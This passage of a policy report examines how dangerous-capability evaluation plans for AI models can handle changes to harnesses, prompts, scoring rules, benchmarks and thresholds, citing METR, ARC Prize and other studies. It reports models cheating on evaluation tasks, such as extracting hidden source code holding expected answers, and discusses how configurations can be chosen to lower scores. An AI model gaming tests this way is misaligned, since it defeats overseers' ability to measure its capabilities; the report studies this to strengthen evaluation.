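Fibresolve's developers changed their product but not the test. They could say that the new version was no worse because they tested both versions on the same patients and against the same correct answers. People revising an AI evaluation plan need permission to change the test itself, so they lose that fixed basis for comparison.

In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has permission to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the plan included retraining. If AI evaluation plans followed the same rule, the institute could never use an advance approval to replace a harness.

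Q12 has a closer precedent in its annex on analytical procedures, the laboratory tests that check a drug's quality. For certain procedures, a company can switch to a new version and notify the regulator afterwards if a comparison planned beforehand shows that the new version performs at least as well as the old one. A chemist can test this by adding a known amount of an impurity to a sample and seeing which version measures it more accurately.

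A testing institute usually has no such sample, because it doesn't know the most that a model can do. It also can't require the old and new harnesses to give similar scores, since a better harness should give higher ones. But it can test a new harness by running the same model with both and comparing how many tasks the model solves. If the model solves more with one harness, and that harness doesn't supply the solutions, the other was leaving some of the model's ability unused.

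### An entry for replacing the harness

In the hypothetical plan, the institute gives the model 200 cyber tasks with harness A. An entry that approves a replacement in advance could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace harness A with one that attackers could obtain and that gives the model at least the same tools; keep the tasks, scoring, computing budget and threshold |
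| Trigger | Someone publishes such a harness at least four weeks before testing starts |
| Data | 100 practice tasks, separate from the 200, and an older model |
| Setting up | The institute adjusts the new harness on other tasks, then fixes its version and settings |
| Acceptance criteria | The older model solves significantly more practice tasks with the new harness, at the 2.5% level, and reviewers find no run in which the harness supplied the solution |
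| If it passes | The institute uses the new harness for all 200 tasks and informs the developer |
| If it fails | The institute keeps harness A and records the comparison |
| Impact | More models will cross the threshold, and earlier scores will no longer be comparable |

This is an adaptation, although not one that E20 would cover.

Suppose the older model solves 10 practice tasks with harness A and 25 with the new harness. Of these, it solves 3 only with harness A and 18 only with the new one. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those 21 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this favourable to the new harness would occur less than 0.1% of the time, so the new harness passes. If the older model had instead solved 13 tasks with the new harness, with 7 solved only with the new harness and 4 solved only with harness A, the probability would be about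 27%, and the institute would keep harness A.

This decision doesn't require running the new model, so the new model's score can't influence the choice of harness. However, the older model used in its place may respond differently to the same harness. For example, a harness that breaks every task into small steps might help an older model but hold back a newer one that plans better without it.

The impact assessment should explain where the 20% threshold came from. If experts chose it because a model that solves a fifth of these tasks would be useful to criminals, the threshold can stay. If they chose it because a harmless older model scored 12% with harness A, they need to reconsider it, because the same model might score 25% with the new harness. The entry doesn't cover a new threshold, so changing the threshold would be an amendment.

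The entry also has to be compulsory. A device manufacturer can skip a permitted change without breaking its PCCP. This does little harm, because the manufacturer wants its improvements and the FDA has already accepted the device without them. An AI developer usually has an interest in avoiding the change, so it would have good reason to keep harness A if the entry were optional. For the same reason, the institute should run the comparison itself, whereas a device manufacturer runs its own tests.

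### Changes that nobody can list

The parties can write similar entries for other predictable changes, such as replacing leaked tasks from a sealed reserve or increasing the computing budget as computing gets cheaper. They can't do this for a change that nobody has imagined. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU plans to introduce PCCPs for medical devices, likewise notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply.

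A regulator can cover more changes by approving a whole class of them. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions, with a plan that allows any phone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add a phone that didn't exist when the FDA authorised the plan, but adding a heat-sensing camera requires a new submission. The harness entry likewise describes the kind of harness that qualifies without naming one.

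A class of changes can be too broad to be useful. An entry that said "use the best available methods" would cover almost anything, but it would leave the parties to argue later about which methods were best, when they might already know the model's score. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act exempts a change from a new assessment if the provider defined it at the first one, but doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

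Some surprises would also make the comparison in the entry meaningless. For example, if the new model gets into networks by deceiving employees instead of exploiting software flaws, a better harness for the 200 tasks wouldn't help, because the tasks contain no employees to deceive. The institute would need different tasks and a new threshold, and no result on the old tasks could show whether the new ones were good enough. A change like that has to be approved case by case.

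## How far do model scores move when only the test method changes?

How tightly an evaluation plan should control its test methods depends on how much those methods can change the score. Changing some settings moves the score less than repeating an identical run does, but changing others can take the same model from near zero to near full marks.

### Prompt wording and format

Early studies found that trivial details of a prompt could change a model's score substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the score of LLaMA-2-13B, a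 small open model, differed by 76 points between formats. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the researchers recommended reporting a range of scores across formats.

Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. One model, Gemma-2, scored from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the template, when the researchers counted the option it rated most probable as its answer. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

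Human annotators checked a sample and gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Wording therefore still affects which questions a model gets right, even when the gains and losses roughly cancel out in the total score.

It isn't clear that newer models are less sensitive to the prompt. Hua and colleagues think modern models are less sensitive than their reputation suggests, but *Promptception* (2025), a study of questions about images, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro varied more with the prompt than mid-sized open models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved, although some of the most striking results it reviews come from models as old as Llama 2.

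### Reading the answer

After a model replies, a program has to find the answer in the text, a step called *extraction*. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates this step by having Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 maths problems once and scoring the same replies with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.4%. Taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.6%.

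Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. These are some of the largest effects they found:

| Setting | Model | Score one way | Score the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit replies to 5 tokens (word fragments), or allow 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Require the whole reply to match the answer, or only its beginning | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
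| Count unreadable replies as wrong, or leave them out | Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the service that ran it rejected any token limit below 16, so the scoring program graded error messages, a few of which happened to contain the right letter. Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies to 1,000 questions, and both were correct.

Most effects were much smaller. Among the models affected, the median difference between extraction rules on one benchmark was 1.3 points. But a reply that the extraction rule can't parse usually counts as wrong, and on a test for dangerous capabilities the developer has little reason to look for a fault that lowers the score.

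Rehearsing on an older model won't catch every such fault. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching rules failed to parse 5% of the GPQA answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and 21% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. The institute also has to check how many of the new model's replies its scoring method couldn't parse.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) makes such a check easier by recording which method produced each verdict. If pattern matching fails on a multiple-choice reply, a language model tries to identify the chosen letter. But the benchmark leaves out any reply that neither method can read, the policy that gave Gemma-4 its 100%. This does little harm when only a few replies are unreadable, so a plan that allows it should also set a maximum for how many can be left out.

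Berriche and colleagues recommend storing the model's replies, which lets an institute correct a scoring fault without running the model again. Stored replies also make it easy to try different extraction rules until one gives the score the institute wants, so the plan should set the rule before the model produces any replies.

### Choosing a configuration to get a result

An engineer rarely changes only one setting, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* measured how often a free choice among several can produce a wanted result. (*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives the result the researcher wants.) The researchers used two tasks to which they knew the true answer:

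- Models sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers took all of them to be human-written. They counted a result as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of them AI-generated.
- Models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was truly lower about half the time. A result counted as hacked if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

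The 11 configurations included a plain prompt, prompts that leaned towards the wanted answer, worked examples, more or less randomness in the output, and batches of ten items. The researchers ran them on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, one of which gave no usable answers. Counting from the scores they published gives these totals for the existing models:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
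|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 137 | 135 |
| Combinations that gave the wanted result | 21 (15%) | 33 (24%) |
| Usable models with at least one such configuration | 11 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

Someone who picked one of the 11 configurations at random would have got the false result they wanted between 15% and 24% of the time. By trying all 11 and reporting the best, they would have got it from 85% of the models.

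On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their plan and committed to testing the next eligible model, which turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had hacked GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, only one also hacked Grok 4.20. The researchers then tested five later models. Across all the releases, the hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

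The protection was weaker but still substantial when a researcher chose the configuration strategically. At least 60% of hacks failed to carry over when the researcher registered the configuration with the most extreme result or the best record so far. When all the models came from one company, at least half failed, though these samples were small. The study team also planted real effects in the diary data, and tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat tests on the same model.

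These figures probably overstate how easily a configuration can bias a model. A model that chose between the two days by tossing a coin would have about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times in 100. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached 59%, the level that an ordinary significance test on 100 pairs would require. Many of the hacks were therefore probably due to chance and wouldn't be expected to carry over to the next model.

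Comparing the hacks with all the usable combinations, including those from the later models, supports this. In the diary task, a configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, against 24% for all combinations. In the review task, the gap was wider, at 26% against 12%. This suggests that some configurations biased several models in the same direction. A developer that chooses a configuration after seeing the scores can exploit either luck or bias. Making it choose before the model exists removes only the luck, because it can still propose a prompt that it knows lowers the scores of all its models. The institute should therefore choose the settings or at least test them.

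Four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so waiting for a better model does not remove the need to commit to a method. Of the other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave no usable answers on the diaries, and only Claude Opus 4.8 resisted hacking on both tasks. The review results hint at improvement, since none of the five models after Grok 4.20 reached 3%. But on the diaries, GPT-5.5 gave the wanted result with five of the seven configurations that worked.

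### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores by how much reasoning the model was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
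|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so the model can still use its earlier work. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at any one setting is about as large or larger. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness.

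OpenAI had already described the cause in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Turning on the two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

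The two scores were both valid, but reporting only one made a misleading comparison easy. OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between 7.8% and 62.7%, since both scores came from that harness.

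ARC Prize now publishes a Standard harness score to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and an adapter score to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A test for dangerous capabilities needs the second kind of score, because attackers can use those features too.

Switching harness often changes scores much less than this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the test without switching. On a larger set, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The larger differences depended on the model. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model but led another harness by 14 points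 with a different model.

The size of the effect differed in other comparisons. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the scores of seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-5 scored 46% with one harness and 12% with another.

A likely explanation is that a harness matters most when it withholds something the task requires. The coding harnesses that Liu and Han compared all let the model see its earlier steps, whereas ARC's Standard harness discards reasoning that the model needs in a long game. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal effort and 73.4% when they connected it fully. An institute can therefore get a falsely reassuring score even from a respected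 harness if it sets the harness up badly.

A plan that names a harness but not its version leaves the test method largely unspecified, since popular harnesses get more than two updates a day. Internet access also matters, since DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official solution in 71% of trials in early runs with web access, and Liu and Han had to discard those runs.

### When the model cheats

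The institute may also have to decide whether a solved task counts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

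| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be right, but METR had to choose its fallback evidence after its main measurement had failed, and a plan can name that evidence beforehand.

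The same dispute could decide the outcome of the hypothetical plan. Suppose the model solves 36 of the 200 cyber tasks as intended and 12 by cheating. Its score is 18% if cheating counts as failure, 19% if the institute discards those tasks, and 24% if cheating counts as success. Only the last method puts the score above the 20% threshold and triggers the safeguards.

The right rule for handling cheating depends on the hazard being tested. If a model finds the answer to a biology question in a badly hidden file, the result is not evidence of its knowledge of biology, so the institute should repair the task and run it again. If a model breaks into the scoring system during a cyber test, it has shown some of the ability the test is meant to detect, and recording a failure would be falsely reassuring. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats,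 so the institute can't treat that wording and the rule on cheating as entirely separate settings.

### What to fix and what to vary

A plan for the 200 cyber tasks could treat its settings as follows:

| Setting | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|
| Extraction rule, including any model used as a judge | Fix it after trying it on older models' replies |
| Unreadable or cut-off replies | Fix how they count, and the share above which the run is invalid |
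| Cheating | Fix a rule for each hazard |
| Internet access, reply length, reasoning effort and computing budget | Fix |
| Prompt wording and format | Name several versions and use the average score |
| Harness | Name two or three, with their versions, and go by the best |

The first three rows cover how to interpret a reply, and there is rarely a good reason to score the same reply in several ways. The institute can vary the last two because nobody knows at signing which prompt or harness will suit a model that doesn't exist yet. Fixing one prompt or harness in advance prevents anyone from picking a favourable score, but it also commits everyone to a method that may work badly.

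Suppose the new model solves 25% of the tasks with two of the three harnesses in the plan and 15% with the third, a gap within the range that Liu and Han found. If the parties had picked one harness at random and kept to it, the score would fall below 20% about 35% of the time. If the institute runs all three and uses the highest score, that score will fall below 20% at most 5% of the time.

Taking the highest score across harnesses makes safe models fail more often, because each extra run is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. The institute can avoid most of this by comparing the harnesses on practice tasks first and then using the best one for all 200 tasks.

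For prompt wording, the average score is fairer than the highest, as long as none of the versions is much worse than the rest. Differences between sensible wordings are mostly small and unpredictable, so the highest score would partly reflect luck. Averaging need not require more test runs, because the institute can assign each of the 200 tasks at random to one of five wordings. However, 40 tasks per wording are too few to show which wording is best.

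Reporting every score also shows whether the decision depends on the method. If a model scores between 8% and 13% under every method in the plan, there is little reason to argue about the prompt. If it scores between 14% and 26%, reporting only one of those scores would hide how uncertain the result is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that how closely harnesses agree when ranking the same models varies greatly between benchmarks, and it recommends this kind of reporting for harnesses.

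A range can mislead because, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out, the person who decides which variations to run can choose ones that happen to agree. The plan therefore has to list the variations before testing, specify which score decides, and require the institute to publish them all.

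## How should a saturated or faulty benchmark be replaced?

Even if a plan fixes every setting, its tasks can stop being useful. Models may eventually solve nearly all of them, the tasks may contain errors, or their solutions may leak into training data. These problems distort scores in different ways and need different remedies.

| Problem | Effect on a danger test | Remedy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
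| Saturation | Every new model crosses the threshold | Write harder tasks | Convert it to the new tasks |
| Errors | The score may be too low or too high | Repair the tasks and rescore stored answers | Usually keep it |
| Leakage | The score is too high | Swap in unseen tasks of the same kind | Keep it if the new tasks are equally hard |

### Saturation

The software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons became too easy for the best models in 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Three weeks later it added results for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval Lee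 cites runs from 5 to 66 hours. In a progress report for February, METR already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In May it put a notice on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

When a model's ability is near the top of what a suite can measure, its estimated time horizon can depend on details that shouldn't matter. METR fits a curve relating success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Those few failures flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed them to successes in the data, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours to offset the effect of the easy failures.

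METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It came about nine months after METR had called the old suite nearly saturated, so a developer and an institute that wait for saturation before writing new tasks may have no useful test for most of a year.

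A saturated test of dangerous capabilities can still support a decision. A model that solves 95% of the 200 cyber tasks in the hypothetical plan is clearly above the 20% threshold, so saturation alone is no reason to lift the safeguards.

### Errors and leaks

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard maths problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from the original 50.

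OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in February 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%.

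OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. A replacement can have faults too, and in July OpenAI audited another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Correcting errors in a benchmark can reverse a decision. Suppose a model solves 36 of the 200 cyber tasks, or 18%, which is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to apply the safeguards. The institute then finds that 40 of the tasks reject every correct solution. The model solved 36 of the 160 working tasks, or 22.5%, which is over the threshold.

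Leakage is harder to establish. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR recalculated each model's horizon without them. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. METR suspects that this drop reflects the model's skill at optimising machine-learning code rather than leakage. The difference came almost entirely from a few public tasks of that kind, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other such tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

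### What a revision does to past results

METR's January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, shows how much past results can move. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors or models could easily cheat. It then estimated 14 models' horizons again. These are five of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
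|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a plan had required safeguards for models with time horizons above three hours, GPT-5 would have needed them under the new suite but not the old one. Progress also appeared faster on the new suite, where horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. METR had no rigid criteria for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks their mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

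Results can also change when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. Until 3 March 2026, METR's analysis included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. An evaluation plan should therefore name the version of the analysis code as well as the version of the tasks.

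METR published enough for outsiders to follow both changes. It released its analysis code and the data from both suites, listed the old and new estimates side by side with their intervals, and keeps a dated log of corrections on its results page.

It also carried out *bridging runs*, which means running the old and new versions of a test on the same models. This was important because METR had changed its testing software along with its tasks, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR ran three models in all four combinations, with these horizons in minutes:

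| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate with either software, while the new software lowered it only on the old tasks. The intervals are wide, about a factor of two in each direction for o3, so the smaller differences mean little. Without the middle two columns, readers could not tell how much of the change came from the tasks.

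METR had estimates for 33 models on the old suite but re-estimated only 14, partly because some models were no longer available. An institute that expects to replace a test should keep access to several older models, or use models whose weights it can store.

### Carrying a threshold across

Suppose a plan requires safeguards for any model that solves 80% of a set of tasks, and the institute replaces the set with a harder one. Keeping the threshold at 80% would let more capable models avoid the safeguards. The institute needs to find the score on the new tasks that corresponds to 80% on the old ones.

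*Item response models* can do this. They estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and place both on the same scale. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Rearranged, the formula gives $\theta-b=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the log-odds of success.

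If every old task has difficulty 0, a model that solves 80% of them has an ability of $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. If every new task has difficulty 2, that model solves a share of them equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.39-2)}}\approx 0.35.$$

An 80% threshold on the old test therefore becomes about 35% on the new one. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so a statistician would estimate each task's difficulty, then average the probabilities that a system at the threshold ability would succeed on each new task.

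The difference in difficulty comes from a bridging run. Suppose three older models get these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test | Log-odds, old | Log-odds, new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three models give a difference of 2, as the Rasch model predicts. Real results would vary more. With 200 independent tasks in each test, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly 1.7 to 2.3, so the new threshold would be between 29% and 42%. The institute should use 29% if it wants to avoid false reassurance.

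The Rasch model assumes that success falls with difficulty at the same rate for every AI model. METR's data provide some evidence for this. When METR compared ways of fitting its success curves, a version with one slope for all AI models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

Harder tasks are a bad choice if the threshold is low. By the same calculation, the hypothetical plan's 20% threshold would become 3.3% on the harder tasks. To keep the false reassurance rate at 2.5%, the institute could pass a model only if it solved at most one of the 200 new tasks, compared with 28 of the old ones. A safe model that solves 10% of the old tasks would pass the old test about 97% of the time but the new one only about 20%. The institute should add hard tasks to track the best models, but it also needs plenty of tasks that a model at the threshold would sometimes solve.

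METR's method avoids some of this work by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A new four-hour task goes on the same scale as an old one, even if no model has attempted both. But the scale is uneven, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted an item response model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let each task's difficulty differ from what its human time would predict. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

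The time people need to complete a task is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. An institute that sets a threshold in hours should still do a bridging run when it adds longer tasks.

### When the two tests can't be linked

Linking fails if the new tasks measure a different ability. Suppose two models each solve 80% of the old tasks, but one solves 50% of the new ones and the other 10%. No single score on the new test corresponds to 80% on the old one. METR's November tasks may have this problem. They include designing evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful. A model could improve a lot at coding without getting better at designing evaluations. If the gaps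 between models' old and new scores in a bridging run vary much more than chance would explain, the parties need to agree on a new threshold from scratch.

Bridging models are also of little use if they all score near zero or the maximum. On a 200-task test, going from 100 to 101 solved tasks raises the log-odds by 0.02, but going from 198 to 199 raises them by 0.7, and at 200 they are infinite. The institute should therefore do the bridging run while some models still score in the middle range on both tests, or include older and weaker models.

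Leaked answers also distort the link. If the bridging models were trained on the old solutions, the old tasks look easier than they are, and the converted threshold is too low. The institute can use models trained before the leak or leave out the leaked tasks.

### Deciding in advance when to retire a test

The parties can write the conditions for retiring a test into the plan, in the appendix for that hazard. For the 200 cyber tasks, they might choose these:

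| Trigger | Start work on a replacement | Retire or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Any released model solves 60% | Models from two developers solve 90%, or a model that both parties accept as harmless crosses the threshold |
| Audited errors | Reviewers find faults in 5% of the tasks | Reviewers find faults in 10% |
| Leakage | Anyone finds one solution in public | Solutions to 5% of the tasks are public, or a model recites private answers |

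The exact numbers are debatable, but the lower headroom figure matters because a new test takes months to build and a bridging run needs models with mid-range scores.

The condition about a harmless model detects a test that is no longer informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that if an attack method works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike, its failure on a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe. Similarly, if harmless and dangerous models are equally likely to cross a threshold, crossing it is no evidence of which kind a model is.

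Time horizons need a different headroom rule because they have no maximum score. The parties could retire a suite when the upper end of the confidence interval is more than four times the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 4.4 on METR's old suite, so this rule would have retired that suite. On the new suite, the ratio was 2.3 for Opus 4.5 but 5.5 for Opus 4.6, so the rule would have retired the new suite soon afterwards.

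Reviewers should audit all 200 tasks instead of a sample. If they checked 50 and found three faulty ones, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 17%. A full audit also covers the tasks that models usually solve. An audit limited to tasks that models often fail, like OpenAI's, will mostly miss tests that accept wrong answers.

If a new model scores better on public tasks than on private ones, the institute should investigate possible leakage but not automatically retire the benchmark, given METR's experience with Opus 4.6. Published solutions are a stronger reason to retire it, since the institute can confirm that they exist without running the model.

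### Could a developer call a test faulty because its model failed?

A developer could argue after testing that the benchmark was already obsolete, and it might be right. The plan can make this harder by requiring the institute to check the triggers shortly before testing, using released models and the tasks themselves. A developer that has accepted the result of that check will have a weaker case a month later.

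Some faults will still be found afterwards. Suppose the new model solves 44 of the 200 tasks, or 22%, and the developer shows that the answer checker accepted wrong solutions to eight of those 44. Correcting only those eight would reduce the score to 36, or 18%, and the safeguards would no longer apply. Instead, reviewers who don't know which tasks the model solved should recheck all 200. If they also find 12 tasks where the checker rejects correct solutions, and the stored answers show that the model had solved seven of them, the corrected score is 43, or 21.5%, and the safeguards still apply.

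The developer also shouldn't benefit from the gap between retiring a test and replacing it. If the institute can't repair the test, the safeguards required by its last result should stay in place until the model passes the replacement. This will sometimes keep unnecessary safeguards on a safe model for weeks or months, but it gives the developer a reason to help build a better test.

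## What should happen when elicitation improves after agreement?

A plan's tasks and threshold can stay sound while evaluators get better at drawing out what a model can do. If a model solves 15% of the 200 cyber tasks, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it is bad at breaking into networks or the institute gave it a poor prompt and too little compute.

An institute can improve elicitation in five main ways, most of which appear in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*:

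- It can rewrite the prompt, for example to make the model break a task into steps.
- It can add tools, such as a command line or internet access.
- It can change the *agent scaffold*, the part of the harness that organises the model's work. A scaffold may have one copy of the model plan and another check the result.
- It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks.
- It can raise the *inference budget*, the amount of computing that the model may use on a task. Evaluators usually count this in tokens.

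Outside testers often cannot fine-tune a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that many can only send the model queries and read its replies. Fine-tuning can also fail for mundane reasons. The forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model may do a task better in its own inhuman way than by imitating human demonstrations.

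### How much better methods have raised scores

The largest recent gains in cyber tests came from larger token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

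Other subjects vary more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets above the usual published ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
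| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large, whereas HealthBench scores barely changed with 600 times the computing.

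The gains also depend on scoring. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when they told the model whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for a break-in, because an attacker can usually tell whether it worked, but less realistic for a novice following laboratory instructions.

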